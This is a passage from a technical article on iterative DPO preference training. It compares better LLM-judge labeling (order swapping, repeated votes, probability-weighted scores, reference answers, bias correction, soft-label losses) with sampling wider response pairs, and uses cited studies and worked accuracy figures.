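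After the round, the developer should also sample new responses, grade them and count source marks such as emoji and headings. If these marks have become more common than in the chosen responses while the grades have stayed level, the policy has learned the source's style instead of its quality. Measuring the refusal rate of new responses to unsafe prompts would expose the kind of failure that Razin and colleagues found, which did not show up in the training loss.

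## Can better judging replace wider pairs?

Old checkpoints, smaller models and reference answers all add training text that the policy might seldom write. A developer can avoid this by keeping both sides of every pair on-policy and spending the money on better labels. This looks promising in the label-accuracy model, where halving the judge's error for the best and worst of eight late-round responses helped as much as sampling 200 responses.

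Whether a developer can halve the judge's error depends on what causes it. Some of the error changes from run to run, some depends on which response is shown first, and some comes from rounding scores to whole numbers. The rest comes from the judge's fixed biases or lack of knowledge, which affect every run in the same way.

### Asking in both orders

Many judges favor one position, either the first response they see or the second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far 21 judges departed from choosing each position half the time, and found a range from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes.

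Suppose the judge scores response A above response B by *d*, and adds a bonus *κ* to whichever response comes first. A's lead is then *d* + *κ* when A comes first and *d* − *κ* when B does. The two verdicts agree only if |*d*| is larger than *κ*, so dropping the pairs whose verdict changes with the order removes every label that position decided. The judge's other errors remain, because they are part of *d*.

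A developer can also average the two leads, which cancels *κ* without losing the pair. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge. Combining separate verdicts from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a set of labeled pairs, with ties counted as half right. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner gave 73.1%. Many flipped pairs therefore still contained useful information, though the RewardBench pairs were not sampled from one converged policy.

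### Repeated votes

Repeated votes remove errors that vary at random. If each verdict is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right with probability

$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

Five votes give 68.3% accuracy, and reaching 90% takes about 40 votes. But voting doesn't correct an error the judge repeats. A judge that always prefers the longer of two equally good answers will prefer it in all five votes.

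*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the same comparison. Two small OpenAI models each compared the same two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. A single vote matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time, the majority of three votes matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 votes matched it 95% of the time.

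These figures measure whether the judge agrees with itself, not whether it is right, but they suggest a limit on what voting can achieve. Suppose single votes are 60% accurate, and that they stray from the judge's settled verdict equally often whether that verdict is right or wrong. The settled verdict must then be right on about 64% of pairs, which is the most that voting can reach:

| Votes per pair | Accuracy if all errors are independent | Accuracy with Yagubyan's repeatability |
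|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 61% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 64% |

Close pairs may leave more room for improvement. On the 15 least stable questions, 23.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, which would raise the limit to 69%. But on those questions, matching the settled verdict 90% of the time took 15 votes, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%.

Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero cut the disagreement to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. This makes verdicts more repeatable but does not make them more accurate. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the judges and was also the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

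Using different judges can remove errors peculiar to one model, but judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, those ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine-judge panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes and reports that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

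### Finer scores

When a judge scores responses one at a time, rounding creates ties. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate the responses to 5,000 prompts and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale. With a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the response GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so about 42.5% of the pairs were ties. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%.

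Token probabilities contain more detail. Instead of taking the score the judge outputs, a developer can average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

Suppose the judge's most likely score for each of two radiator answers is 8, with a probability of 60%. For the first answer, the judge gives 9 a probability of 30% and 7 a probability of 10%. For the second, those two probabilities are swapped. The answers tie on their most likely score, but averaging the scores weighted by probability breaks the tie, giving 8.2 for the first and 7.8 for the second.

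Averaging raised Llama 3.3 70B's mean accuracy on ten sets of pairs from 76% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the drop to poorly calibrated probabilities. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two responses on RewardBench were tied, the average was higher for the correct response about 72% of the time.

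They also found that asking the judge to reason before scoring often reduced accuracy, because the judge then put nearly all its probability on one score. Finer scores remove rounding error and the randomness of sampling a score, but they also reproduce the judge's biases more precisely. Computing them requires token probabilities, which most providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't offer. Averaging several sampled scores, as Yuan and colleagues did, is a rougher substitute.

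### Showing the judge a reference answer

Giving the judge a reference answer can correct errors that come from missing knowledge. A judge that doesn't know the heating should be off before someone bleeds a radiator will overlook a response's omission of that step in every vote, but it could notice the step in an engineer's reference answer. The reference never enters the training pair, so it causes no distribution shift and its style can't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

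However, the judge must be able to use the reference. *JudgeLM* (2023) found that judges did poorly if they were fine-tuned without references and then given one, or fine-tuned with references and then given none. A judge may also mark down a good answer because it differs from the reference, especially once the policy's answers are better than the reference.

### Biases that more comparisons can't reveal

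Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a fixed taste. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers response *a*, shown first, to response *b* is

$$\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\big)$$

Here *θ* is a response's quality, *x* a feature such as wordiness, *c* the judge's preference for that feature, and *κ* the judge's position bias. If every *θ* rises by *δx* and *c* falls by *δ*, all the probabilities stay the same. The developer therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge favors wordy answers or the wordy answers are better. But the developer can detect position bias by showing the judge the same two responses in both orders.

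In their experiments, making 26 times as many comparisons provided no evidence about *c*. With five cheaper judges, the basic ranking and majority voting over both orders each recovered 61% of the five best answers out of 30, while correcting for length recovered 85%. But in that test they had made length unrelated to quality. On a set of summaries where people rated longer ones higher, the correction reduced the share recovered from 52% to 43%.

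A developer therefore needs outside information to know when to correct for length. A small set of trusted labels can help. With ten or more labels, Xu and colleagues' test never switched the correction on when length reflected quality, in 6,000 trials at each label count. With 40 labels, it switched the correction on in 59% of the trials where length was misleading. A developer can also have the judge compare short and long versions of the same content. Quality then cancels out, so the verdicts directly show the judge's length preference, which the developer could subtract from the score gap before choosing pairs.

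A stronger judge may need no correction. Most of the frontier models in the study already recovered all five of the best answers, though they cost 10 to 100 times as much per comparison. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini. Yet when Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs with equally good content, it chose the more elaborate answer every time. Late-round pairs are more like the pairs Xu and colleagues used, so low average bias is less reassuring for those rounds.

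### Losses that discount close pairs

A developer can also leave the labels alone and reduce the harm that doubtful ones do. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared two ways to use the score gap *m* in DPO:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss on the left requires a larger lead in implicit reward when the score gap is larger. This gives wide pairs more weight, but a near tie still starts with a weight of about one half, as in ordinary DPO. The scaled loss on the right multiplies each pair's influence by its score gap, so near ties hardly affect the policy.

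They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 11.7% for ordinary DPO, 12.4% for the margin loss and 11.0% for the scaled loss. These differences are too small to separate from noise. Their own method, which compares *pairs* by how clear the preference is in each, reached 14.2% when clear preferences appeared more often in training. When every pair appeared equally often, the model classified held-out preferences more accurately (80.0% compared with 71.1%), but its win rate was only 12.3%. They suspect the model overfitted to weak, noisy preferences.

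None of these losses can separate judge error from differences in quality. In a late round, when error makes up most of the score gap, a loss that gives more weight to wide gaps also gives more weight to large errors.

A loss that allows ties can use the judge's uncertainty instead. If *t* is the estimated probability that the chosen response is better, the loss becomes

$$-t\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

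and the push toward the chosen response is proportional to *t* − σ(Δ). At the start of training, a certain label gives a push of 0.5, a 60% label 0.1 and a tie none. The 60% label gives the same average push as hard labels that are right 60% of the time, but without the noise from recording a slight preference as a certainty. This works only if *t* is accurate. Judges are often overconfident in a single order, so the average over both orders is a safer estimate.

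### What dropping close pairs costs

Discarding near ties is simpler and often helps. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, filtering out pairs with disputed labels improved DPO on almost all benchmarks for a Llama and a Qwen model.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. The drawback therefore grows in late rounds, when more pairs will flip as the policy's responses converge. Suppose the judge's error is three times the spread of quality, and the developer drops the half of random pairs that the judge sees as closest. In the bell-curve model, label accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. The discarded labels were only 54% accurate, so losing them does little harm in itself.

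The larger problem is that the remaining pairs come mostly from prompts on which the policy's answers still vary, such as hard mathematics problems. The filter drops prompts that the policy answers consistently, so training no longer helps prevent it from getting worse at them. The filter also favors pairs on which the judge's bias is strong. If the error in this example is entirely a preference for longer responses, the chosen response is the longer one in 90% of all pairs and in more than 99% of those that remain.

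*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that leaving out items can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The researchers graded items with reworded versions of the same prompt. When they counted only items on which more than half the versions agreed on a score, those scores had the highest correlation with human scores on all three datasets. When they kept the other items and gave them average scores, the advantage over plain averaging disappeared on two of the three.

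To limit these drawbacks, a developer could sample more responses for prompts that are left without pairs, cap the number of pairs from each kind of prompt, and report how many prompts remain after each round.

### Comparing judging budgets

The schemes differ greatly in how much judging they need. A comparison also costs more than a score, because the judge must read two responses:

| Scheme | Judge calls per prompt | Calls for N = 8 | Responses read for N = 8 |
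|---|---|---|---|
| Pair labeled by its source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ranking of the whole list | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| One score per response, then best versus worst | N | 8 | 8 |
| The same, then a check of the pair in both orders | N + 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Three scores per response | 3N | 24 | 24 |
| Every pair, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 |
| Every pair, both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 112 |

Ranking the whole list at once can work well with a strong judge. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on one set of human-labeled pairs, GPT-4o's direct rankings were about as accurate as its separate comparisons. However, the direct rankings were more sensitive to the order of the responses than rankings from the other listwise methods.

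With 24 scores per prompt, a developer could score eight responses three times each or 24 responses once each. In a late round where the judge's error is three times the spread of quality, a best-versus-worst pair from eight responses scored once has a label accuracy of 75%. Scoring 24 responses once raises it to 82%. Scoring eight responses three times raises it to 88% if the error is entirely random, but only to 79% if half of the error's variance is fixed. Repeated scoring also avoids generating 16 more responses, so it may still be the better choice when generation is expensive.

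Even perfect labels would not restore the first round's quality gap. If quality in that round varies as much as the judge's error, the responses the judge picks as best and worst of eight differ in quality by an expected 2.0 units of that error. The gap falls to 0.3 once the spread of quality has shrunk to a third. A perfect judge would raise it only to 0.95. In the earlier example with the same late-round policy, using the initial model's responses as the rejected ones gave a gap of 2.1 with an ordinary judge. Better judging can therefore replace wider pairs only if the policy can learn enough from small, correctly labeled differences.

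### A test at equal cost

No published study appears to have compared wider pairs with better labels at equal cost. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* tested a different question but offers a partial template. It fixed its design before training: 4,000 pairs per selection rule, all built from the same pool of responses, with three training runs per rule and one common evaluator.

A test could give every method the same starting policy, prompts and total budget for generation, judging and training. One group of policies would train on eight on-policy responses with repeated, bias-corrected scores, and another on the best and worst of a larger on-policy batch. A third would use an old checkpoint's responses as the rejected ones and put the saved budget toward more prompts. After the first round, each policy would need to generate its own responses, because a shared pool would no longer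 be on-policy for all of them. The test should run for at least four rounds, since the methods will probably differ most after the responses converge.

People, not the judge that labeled the pairs, should grade the finished policies on open-ended prompts, and programs should check answers to problems with known solutions. People should also check a sample of the training pairs in every round. If the policies trained with better judging had accurate labels but still performed worse than those trained on wider pairs, labeling errors could not be the main reason.
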